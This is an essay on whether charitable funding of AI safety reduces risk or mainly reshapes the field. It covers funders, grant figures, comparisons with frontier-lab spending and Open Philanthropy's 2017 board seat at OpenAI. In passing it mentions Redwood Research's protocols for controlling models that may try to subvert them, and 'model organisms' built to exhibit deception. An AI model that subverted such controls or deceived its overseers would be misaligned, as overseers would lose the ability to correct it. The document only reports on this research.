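# Does charitable funding of AI safety reduce AI risk, or mainly reshape the field around funders' views?

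## Who pays for AI safety work

AI safety philanthropy is money that private donors give to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence. It pays for research, testing, training, policy work and advocacy, mostly outside the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2015, the field's funding was a few million dollars a year. In 2026, its largest grantmaker alone, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), expects to commit more than $1 billion. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

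Some people who follow the field think charitable funding for AI safety is too small, compared with what the labs spend, to change the risk much. Others think the amount matters less than the influence it gives funders over which questions researchers study and whom organisations hire. They disagree about whether that influence makes AI safer or mostly spreads the funders' own views. All of these arguments depend on who gives, how much and through whom, and some of those facts are hard to establish.

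### What the organisations do

An AI safety organisation is one whose stated aim is to reduce serious harm from AI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, separate these groups and their donors from the AI ethics movement, which concentrates on bias, transparency and power. The safety groups focus more on technical research and on catastrophes, up to human extinction, that critics consider speculative. The line is blurry because both communities are concerned with privacy, misinformation and independent auditing, so any total depends on which groups it includes.

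Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* divides the work that Open Philanthropy funded into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means finding out what AI models can do. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of Cybench, a test of hacking ability that Percy Liang's group at Stanford built with its support. Evaluators now use Cybench when they test models for dangerous abilities before release. Safeguards are ways of preventing harm. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, designs protocols meant to hold even if a model tries to subvert them.

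Capacity spending, which most people in the field call field-building, is meant to increase the number of people and institutions working on AI safety. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses and had trained more than 4,500 people by late 2025. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a decade of such spending created a pipeline of talent into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

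### How a grant works

A donor supplies the money, an adviser investigates possible recipients and recommends some of them, and a recipient spends the grant. Open Philanthropy entered the field this way. In August 2015, on its recommendation, Good Ventures gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston research and outreach group, a grant listed in Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. FLI used the money to fund research proposals from a call it had already issued under a $10 million programme that Elon Musk paid for. Money could therefore pass from Moskovitz and Tuna to Good Ventures, then to FLI and then to a university team, and be recorded in several sets of accounts.

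Some grants pay for a named project, while general support grants let the recipient choose how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* recommends a $100,000 grant of this kind while stating reservations about the institute's plans. In 2025, BlueDot received $25.6 million in general support over three years. The recipient of such a grant keeps control of its work, but the funder still decides whether to renew the grant.

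Few people need to agree before a grant is approved. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that a typical grant there now requires active sign-off from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, staff approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up a research institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funds, uses more advisers. Twelve part-time recommenders worked on its main 2026 round, and about 40 other people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for faster grants.

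Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides this into a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other groups, and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is the sole funder at the start, although Resolution intends to raise money elsewhere later. By comparison, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to its entire AI safety portfolio in 2024.

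### From 2015 to 2026

The earliest groups predate this money. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and a small circle of private donors, led by Peter Thiel, funded it. Campos and Schiff trace the culture that grew around it through the "rationalist" community into effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Many later donors came from or through that movement.

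Organised grantmaking began with the Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme, which awarded about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy to 37 research teams (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). In 2016, Open Philanthropy estimated that AI had at least a 10% chance of changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution within 20 years. It moved AI safety near the top of its priorities and gave $5.5 million to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, its largest grant in the field until then (Inside Philanthropy, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*). A year later it made a grant to OpenAI. Total spending on AI safety in 2017 was still only perhaps $9 million.

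Tallinn's SFF followed in 2019. For a few months in 2022, the field seemed to have another very large donor in Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The FTX Future Fund opened that February and gave AI safety projects about $32 million by August. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund shut down, and some recipients had to give money back.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building later grew steeply, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year, including $352 million in August alone. It says it is giving more because very powerful AI may arrive sooner than its staff had expected, and because organisations need time to grow before an expected wave of new donors. It also gives heavily to other causes. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional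 Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts its 2026 commitment to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell at $1 billion.

### The main funders now

The fullest current list is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, updates as funders publish new figures. These are its larger entries as of November 1, 2026. Many are best guesses.

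| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Good Ventures | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | UK fund that pools over a dozen donors | not given | $100M |
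| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |

FLI, which received funding in 2015, now also funds others and made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation and a promise by Anthropic's seven co-founders are signs that money is arriving from AI companies' own shares. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity.

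Governments pay for some of the work, often jointly with the same donors. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute announced the fund's first awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In the US, Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation planned to spend on AI safety grants for 2023 and 2024.

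Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 money in Manifund's full list. Its share of the 2026 column is about 54%, mainly because of the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, whose figures are projections. Counting by funder also understates how much depends on Moskovitz's fortune, since he is paying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF's main 2026 round recommended. Tallinn is paying the other $34.10 million. Some recipients have several backers, but these can come from the same group of eight funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists three of the eight, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, among the supporters of one research group. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence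 had brought in little money from newly convinced donors.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures account for a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and says that other donors could correct its blind spots. It gives the example of technical safety research, where it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to such work. The Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of this research.

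### Why the totals disagree

Totals differ even for one funder in one year. For 2025, Coefficient Giving reports $351 million, its public database lists $324.3 million for its main AI fund, and Manifund counts $409 million by adding a second fund, which covers catastrophic risks in general. The database also lags badly. By the autumn of 2026 it listed $240.6 million of AI grants for 2026, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August, and the Resolution grant was missing. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) revised a count after a reader pointed out that the database might omit as much as half of the year's spending on catastrophic risks.

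The 2026 figure also counts commitments that will be spent over several years. It includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, so part of that billion will pay salaries in 2028 and after. A funder's total may also include grants outside AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies SFF's 89 recipients individually and assigns about $29 million of the $34 million total to AI.

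Estimates of AI safety philanthropy in 2024 differ several-fold. Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Other counts give $110 million to $130 million. The Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, lists about $120 million to $150 million a year, with only $65 million of it from Coefficient Giving. The low counts can't be right for 2024, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million. The high estimate is hard to account for with named donors. Adding SFF's $41 million and something under $30 million from Longview brings the total to around $240 million. Reaching even $450 million would take another $200 million from smaller or undisclosed donors, or a broader definition of the field. The true figure is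 probably between the low counts and the high estimate, but nobody has published a list that would settle it.

Projections are even less reliable. In the summer of 2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected $350 million from Longview that year by doubling its growth over the first half. By November the estimate was $200 million, taken from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. SFF, by contrast, gave more than twice the top of its own forecast for its main round.

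The largest estimate in circulation, $2.879 billion, comes from an October 2026 map by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the field. The map attributes about 71% of the total, or roughly $2 billion, to Coefficient Giving. The total combines past grants with projections of future ones, so it is neither a year's spending nor money that organisations have already received. It also includes transfers between funders and grantees, which can count the same dollar twice, as when Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot and BlueDot pays a trainee. The 71% is more believable than the total because it is close to the share in Manifund's list for 2025. An earlier count by Weiss-Blatt put the total above $1 billion and traced much of it to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump,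 had used that earlier count to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured.

### What a grant changes

The amount donors gave does not measure how much their giving changed. Suppose a funder gives a research group $1 million and the group hires five people. Without that grant, another donor would have given $600,000 and the group would have hired three. The grant's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, is two researchers, plus whatever the other donor does with the $600,000. The grant works out to $200,000 per researcher hired but, leaving aside the other donor's money, $500,000 per additional researcher.

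The funder then offers a second million dollars. The group has already hired its strongest applicants and its senior staff have little time left to supervise, so this money adds three useful researchers, compared with five from the first million. The marginal effect is what the next dollar achieves, here three researchers per million. The average across both grants is four per million, which overstates what another donor should expect.

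Musk's money would have covered about $6 million of the roughly $7 million awarded in the 2015 programme even without Open Philanthropy's contribution. In its follow-up review, Open Philanthropy (2017) therefore asked which projects it had been "responsible for funding", and these were far fewer than the 37 winners.

Coefficient Giving tells outside donors that it can usually find them grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. One reason is that Good Ventures passes over some good opportunities. Conservative policy groups, for instance, benefit from donors who are recognisably conservative. Another is that many recipients want only a minority of their budget from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. This is leverage, an effect on other people's money or decisions that is large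 for the size of the grant. The multiple is Coefficient Giving's own estimate, made in an appeal for donors, so it should be discounted somewhat.

The same group of five can illustrate the dispute over influence. Suppose four of the researchers already shared the funder's worries about AI and would have looked for work in the field anyway. The fifth was content in another branch of computer science and changed subject for the salary. Supporting the four is selection, which means funding people who already hold the funder's view. Supporting the fifth is redirection, which means causing someone to work on, or say, something they otherwise would not. Asking the researchers for their opinions wouldn't reveal who had been redirected, because all five would agree with the funder. Selection can still reshape a field without changing anyone's mind, if researchers with other views can't find funding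 and leave.

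## The argument that the sums are too small to matter

According to this argument, the risk from AI depends mostly on what the frontier labs build and how carefully they build it. The labs make those choices under pressure from investors, competitors and their own staff, and outside grants are a tiny part of the money involved. Even a well-spent grant would therefore change very little.

Anthropic's plan to list its shares has produced good evidence about how one lab makes decisions. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed in October, Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. A donor who funds safety research at an outside group gets no vote through the special share or the trust.

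Anthropic's existing spending commitments limit what those people can decide. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, adds up $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value, so it has to keep selling models that customers will pay for. Competition adds to this pressure. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company's core plan is to have AI automate AI research, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

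In November, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules, but Anthropic wrote both the definition and the rules.

Someone making this argument can accept that many of the labs' staff worry about safety. They can add that an employee who works on a model before release and can threaten to resign has more effect on it than anyone a donor could hire.

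### Philanthropy beside the labs' budgets

Coefficient Giving's share of Manifund's list implies that AI safety philanthropy came to about $570 million in 2025 and should reach about $1.85 billion in 2026. For OpenAI, Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) draws on the company's audited accounts, and *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社), gives the portion spent on research and development. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) includes OpenAI's 2026 budget for compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, from testimony by the company's president. For Anthropic, Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives compute spending for the third quarter of 2026, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped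 in the third quarter* (2026) gives total operating expenses.

| Lab spending | Amount | All AI safety philanthropy that year, as a share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research and development, 2025 | $19B | 3.0% | 财联社 |
| OpenAI total spending, 2025 | $34B | 1.7% | Zitron |
| OpenAI planned compute, 2026 | $50B | 3.7% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic compute, at its Q3 2026 rate | $40B a year | 4.6% | Josh You |
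| Anthropic operating expenses, at its Q3 2026 rate | $70B a year | 2.6% | Nolan |

Each row compares the whole philanthropic field with a single lab. The share falls to about 2% when measured against the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic together. Google is harder to compare because it divides its chips between Google DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's compute at the end of 2025, and can't tell whether that was more than OpenAI had. Adding a third lab of about that size would lower the share further.

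The 2026 total includes multi-year grants, which makes these percentages too high, but the labs' compute bills include the cost of answering customers' queries, which overstates their research spending and makes the percentages too low. Correcting both errors would change the percentages, but philanthropy would still be a few percent of what the labs spend.

Comparing AI safety philanthropy with companies' long-term spending commitments makes it look even smaller, but the comparison is less meaningful. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. One year of AI safety philanthropy is about 0.2% of that. But the commitments run for about two decades, so they average around $45 billion a year, which is close to what Anthropic already spends on compute. OpenAI's equivalent figure is a plan, which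 can change quickly. The company raised its compute projection by $256 billion between February and July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

Cash is a better measure of what a lab could do at short notice. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would pay for AI safety philanthropy at its 2026 level for 79 years. Reporters who read the October prospectus gave different figures for the company's cash and short-term investments. Tully gives $122 billion, and Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, gives more than $130 billion, a difference of several times the field's annual budget. OpenAI is using up its money much faster. It is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash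 Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

Philanthropic funding has also grown more slowly than AI companies' compute spending since 2024. Coefficient Giving's commitments will have grown about sixfold in the two years to 2026. By You's estimates, compute spending triples each year at OpenAI and quadruples at Anthropic, which would be ninefold and sixteenfold growth over the same period. But for 2026 alone, Manifund's figures imply that total giving will more than triple, about as fast as OpenAI's compute budget.

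### The labs' own safety work

The accounts used in these comparisons don't separate safety from other research. People have tried to estimate the safety share by counting publications and staff, but neither method works very well.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure safety's share of the labs' research. The January study covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in DeepMind's index. It used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, about making models more capable, or about something else, and then fitted a statistical trend for each lab. Safety's share of publications fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind, where much of the output concerned applications and experimental capabilities. This was surprising because people in AI safety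 usually rank Anthropic first.

The count is a poor measure of effort, though. It gives a post on a company's front page the same weight as a paper in an index. The confidence intervals for the three labs overlap or nearly do. Anthropic also publishes much of its alignment work on a separate site that the count left out, so its true share is probably higher, and the omission may explain part of the decline. A bigger problem is that all three labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, since competitors could copy it. A lab could therefore publish mostly safety papers while spending nearly all its money on something else.

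The 2026 headcount estimates are also rough, but they measure something closer to effort. In March, the columnist Parmy Olson estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred at most. Olson compared investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money for more powerful systems. Anthropic alone has several thousand employees, judging by Fried's figure for revenue per employee. However, job titles are a poor guide to who works on safety, because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may work on a product team.

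It is also unclear what should count as safety. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected the 80 papers on safe AI development that the three labs published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, covered better ways of training models on human feedback. That method began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so a lab with no interest in catastrophic risk would still pay for it. Leaving those papers out would cut the labs' published safety work by 39%.

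### Three comparisons

Someone who says the money is too small may mean that a grant is small compared with a lab's budget. The figures above show that this is true, and that donors can't outbid a lab for researchers or chips it really wants. But they don't show how much safety work the labs do, because a company can spend $50 billion on compute and use very little of it for safety.

A different claim is that outside safety work is small beside the safety work inside the labs. Nobody has established this, and it could easily be false. The $570 million that donors gave in 2025 equals 3% of OpenAI's research and development spending that year. The philanthropic field was therefore larger than OpenAI's safety effort if OpenAI put less than 3% into safety, but OpenAI's effort was more than three times as large if it put in 10%. Headcounts don't settle which is larger. If the labs employ 400 safety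 researchers at $1 million a year each, their pay would be $400 million, less than donors gave in 2025, but these researchers also use expensive compute, which could multiply the total. Some of the donors' money goes to courses and policy work, so their share of technical research alone would look smaller.

The last claim is that one more grant is small beside existing philanthropy. This is true for most donors. A gift of $1 million would be about 0.05% of the 2026 total, and even the $160 million for Resolution is under 9%. But the claim would be just as true if the labs had no money, so it can't support the view that philanthropy as a whole is powerless. It also doesn't make a small gift poor value, since a $10,000 gift that achieves a hundredth of what $1 million achieves does equally well per dollar. A gift's relative size should worry a donor only if earlier money has already paid for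 the best opportunities.

### From share to effect

Even if the shares were known exactly, they would measure the effect of outside work only if outside money bought the same thing as the labs' money and 1% more effort always produced 1% more progress.

Nobody knows the real ratio, but suppose labs put four times as much effort into safety as outsiders do. Outsiders would then supply 20% of the total effort, and if progress is proportional to effort, removing their share would cut progress by 20%.

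Research usually has diminishing returns, because people tend to do the most promising work first. In a simple model of this, progress rises as the square root of total effort. If outsiders supply one of five units of effort, progress is √5, or about 2.24, with them and √4, or 2, without them. Removing a fifth of the effort therefore cuts progress by only 10.6%. If outsiders supply a share *s* of the effort, removing them reduces progress by a fraction 1 − √(1 − *s*), which is about half of *s* when *s* is small. At a share of 2%, the loss would be about 1%.

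Diminishing returns therefore strengthen the argument that the sums are too small to matter. The argument is stronger still if the labs would replace some of the lost outside work. If they replaced half of it, total effort would fall only to 4.5, and progress would fall by 5.1%.

Both of these results assume that outsiders and labs work on the same problem. Suppose instead that they work on separate, equally important problems, each with square-root returns. The labs' 4 units of effort then produce 2 units of progress, and the outsiders' 1 unit produces 1. Removing the outsiders cuts total progress from 3 units to 2, a 33% loss, although they still supply only 20% of the effort. They matter more here because no one else works on their problem.

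Independent testing could also matter by making the labs' own work more effective. Suppose outsiders spend their 1 unit testing the labs' safeguards, and untested safeguards protect people half as well because nobody finds the flaws. The labs' 4 units then produce 2 units of protection with testing and 1 without it, so removing the outsiders reduces protection by 50%.

| Assumption | With outsiders | Without | Loss |
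|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, proportional returns | 5.00 | 4.00 | 20% |
| Same problem, square-root returns | 2.24 | 2.00 | 10.6% |
| Same, and labs replace half the lost work | 2.24 | 2.12 | 5.1% |
| Separate, equally important problems | 3.00 | 2.00 | 33% |
| Outsiders test safeguards, which protect half as well untested | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

The effort is the same in every row, but the loss varies tenfold. The 50% only restates the assumption about untested safeguards, so it is not evidence that real testing matters that much. The 33% is not evidence either, because it depends on assuming that the two problems are equally important. If the outsiders' problem mattered only a tenth as much, the loss would be about 5%.

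Square-root returns also reduce what the next donor can achieve. If outsiders work on their own separate problem, tripling their money multiplies their progress by only about 1.7, and each further dollar achieves a little over half of what it did before. Donors are in roughly this position after the growth of 2026, unless, as Coefficient Giving believes, better opportunities have appeared in the meantime.

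### Work that labs will not do

How far the argument holds in practice depends on how different the outside work is. Delaney and colleagues looked for areas where the labs had published little and had weak reasons to do more. They considered whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it to meet regulations or make its products more useful. They picked out three areas that might progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or academia:

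- Safety by design, which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways (2 of the 80 papers).
- Model organisms of misalignment, which are deliberate small-scale examples of deception or other bad behaviour on which researchers can test remedies (1 paper).
- Multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting (no papers).

The labs can later fill gaps like these. Anthropic has since published work on model organisms, so a donor who chose that area in 2024 because the labs were neglecting it would need to reconsider now. The labs had also published nothing on controlling models that may be working against them, the subject of Redwood Research's protocols. Delaney and colleagues left that area off their list of likely long-term gaps, which suggests that they expected the labs to take it up. If the labs do take up an area, early outside work may still have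 produced results sooner, but later grants there become more like those in the rows of the table where everyone works on the same problem.

Labs have a harder time providing independent assessments. They test their own models, and 9 of the 80 papers were about such tests, but a company that profits from releasing a model can't give a disinterested opinion on whether to release it, however much it spends. Labs also have little reason to publish a comparison of how much compute each of them has. Epoch AI, one of Coefficient Giving's grantees, works this out from disclosures, press reports and data on chips. In such cases, you can tell almost nothing about a grant's effect from its size relative to a lab's budget.

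Outside testers still depend on the labs to give them access to the models and to act on what they find. Access may be getting easier, since Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company whatever its competitors do. But the lab decides whether to act on the findings, unless a government or a customer forces it to. If the lab releases the model unchanged, the 50% in the last row becomes zero. This part of the original argument still holds, but it concerns control more than money, because a tester with ten times the budget would face the same difficulty.

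The argument is strongest for research that the labs do anyway and that needs their largest models, such as improving how those models learn from human feedback. A donor to that research adds a little to a big effort with diminishing returns. The argument is weaker for interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal workings. The labs published 19 papers on it, but Delaney and colleagues note that academics can make progress on it without the largest models. The argument fails for independent testing and other work that the labs can't or won't do. Whether a grant for such work reduces risk depends on how good the work is and whether anyone with power over the models uses it.

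## The argument that influence matters more than the sum

Because the labs decide what to do with outside findings, some donors have tried to buy a say in the labs' decisions. They reason that a few people at each of a handful of companies will make the most important choices about AI, and that a donor who joins a company's decision-makers early can affect how it later spends billions.

The clearest test of this leverage argument is the $30 million grant to OpenAI that Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2017. Open Philanthropy published its reasons at the time, and OpenAI later became one of the leading labs. In 2026, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, brought former directors' accounts of the board into open court.

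### What Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI, then a nonprofit, could spend as it chose. Open Philanthropy received no equity. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

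OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal because it expected to gain more from the partnership than from anything the money would pay for. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably affect the outcome far more than any group that only worked on reducing risk. It also hoped that a tie to a leading lab would make safety research more respectable and help the careers of people who wanted to do it. Because it found planning ten years ahead very hard, it preferred to "help build a general field and culture" that could respond to many situations, rather than back one line of research.

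OpenAI had launched with a promise to distribute AI as broadly as possible, but Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By March 2017, Open Philanthropy said it knew of no clear disagreement between the two organisations, although OpenAI's staff reviewed the page containing that statement before publication.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy therefore knew OpenAI unusually well for an outsider, but two of its advisers worked for the organization it was funding.

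Open Philanthropy set itself three questions for later:

- Had the partnership led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How closely did Open Philanthropy agree with OpenAI's leaders about the risks from advanced AI?

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one before any renewal, but it hasn't published the deeper review, if it did one. Good Ventures can't still have been paying OpenAI's nonprofit $10 million a year in 2020, because the nonprofit received only $2.7 million from all its donors that year, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Only the second question has an easy answer. Open Philanthropy had picked an important lab, since OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

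### The grant's share of OpenAI's money

OpenAI's first donors promised $1 billion, but most of it never arrived. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) found that the nonprofit had received $133.2 million in donations by the end of 2021. People who call the board seat a bargain usually compare the grant with the promised amount, of which it was 3%. OpenAI (2024) quotes an email in which Musk proposed announcing $1 billion because $100 million would sound "hopeless", and offered to cover whatever others didn't provide.

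OpenAI's actual spending is a better comparison. One common estimate assumes that its 2017 cloud computing bill of $7.9 million was a quarter of its total spending, which gives a budget of about $32 million. Ten million dollars would be just under a third of that. Tax filings show that OpenAI spent $28.7 million that year, which is close to that estimate and makes the share slightly larger. The figure for 2018 comes from the tax return in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*.

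| Part of the grant | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $30M | $1B promised in 2015 | 3% |
| $30M | $133.2M donated by the end of 2021 | 23% |
| $10M | $33.2M donated in 2017 | 30% |
| $10M | $28.7M spent in 2017 | 35% |
| $10M | $51.5M spent in 2018 | 19% |

The nonprofit's spending fell to $3.3 million in 2019 because OpenAI created a for-profit company that year, so a share calculated for 2019 would be meaningless.

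The money also came when OpenAI was short of it. Musk withheld his donations in late 2017 during an argument over who would control a future for-profit. Altman testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring", with very little cash in reserve, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). This matches OpenAI's accounts, which show $6.8 million in cash and short-term savings at the end of 2017, less than three months of spending at that year's rate. Without the first $10 million from Good Ventures, OpenAI would have run out of money before the end of the year unless it had cut spending or found another donor.

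The grant isn't a good example of the leverage argument's claim that a small sum can have a large influence. In 2017, Open Philanthropy was funding about a third of OpenAI, the organisation it hoped to influence. It wrote at the time that funding too much of a recipient's budget can make the recipient answer mainly to the funder and can distort the advice it gets. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI because there were other large donors, though the largest of them stopped paying within months.

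The $30 million was a large share of OpenAI's funding for only a short time. Microsoft invested about $1 billion in the new company in July 2019, and by 2025 OpenAI was spending $30 million about every eight hours. The case supports a narrower claim, that a donor can buy a role in an important company cheaply if it gives before the company is rich.

### Karnofsky's four years on the board

Karnofsky was a director of OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The 2018 tax return lists eight voting directors and puts his time at an average of three hours a week. Board meetings are private, so there is little evidence of what he did with those hours. According to an account from the funder's side, he raised safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but it is hard to show what any one director changes.

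OpenAI published a charter of principles in 2018, while Karnofsky was on the board. He may deserve some of the credit, but Amodei and Christiano held similar views and worked there full time. OpenAI would probably have heard the case for safety from them even if the board seat had gone to someone else.

A later exchange suggests that Karnofsky didn't know about all of OpenAI's practices. When asked in 2022 about agreements that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, he replied that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them. The agreements became a scandal in 2024. If OpenAI was already using them while he was a director responsible for governance, he had missed a practice that kept former staff from warning the public.

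The biggest decision of those years was to create the for-profit. The founders concluded in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for compute. In a timeline of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) dates the agreement to create a for-profit to that summer, only months after a grant to what was then a pure nonprofit. Karnofsky was on the board throughout, but his part in the decision isn't publicly known.

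He left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, which he directed, had disclosed the family tie in 2017. Dario Amodei also co-founded Anthropic, so Open Philanthropy had lost its best-placed contacts at OpenAI as well.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. Some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her as his replacement. If he did, the grant may have kept Open Philanthropy's views represented on the board for two more years. But OpenAI could easily have chosen Toner for her knowledge of AI policy, and nobody has produced a document showing how she was appointed, so it would be wrong to assume that Open Philanthropy controlled the seat.

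### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days. Both sides use this as evidence about the grant. Supporters of the leverage argument can point out that Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, helped to remove the head of a leading lab. Critics reply that the removal failed and Toner lost her seat.

Toner's vote may have been decisive, but only if the person likely to have held her seat otherwise would have backed Altman. The board had shrunk from nine directors in 2022 to six. Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman, and the other two directors were Altman himself and Greg Brockman. If Toner's seat had been empty, the vote would have been three of five, still a majority. If an Altman supporter had held it, the board would have split three to three.

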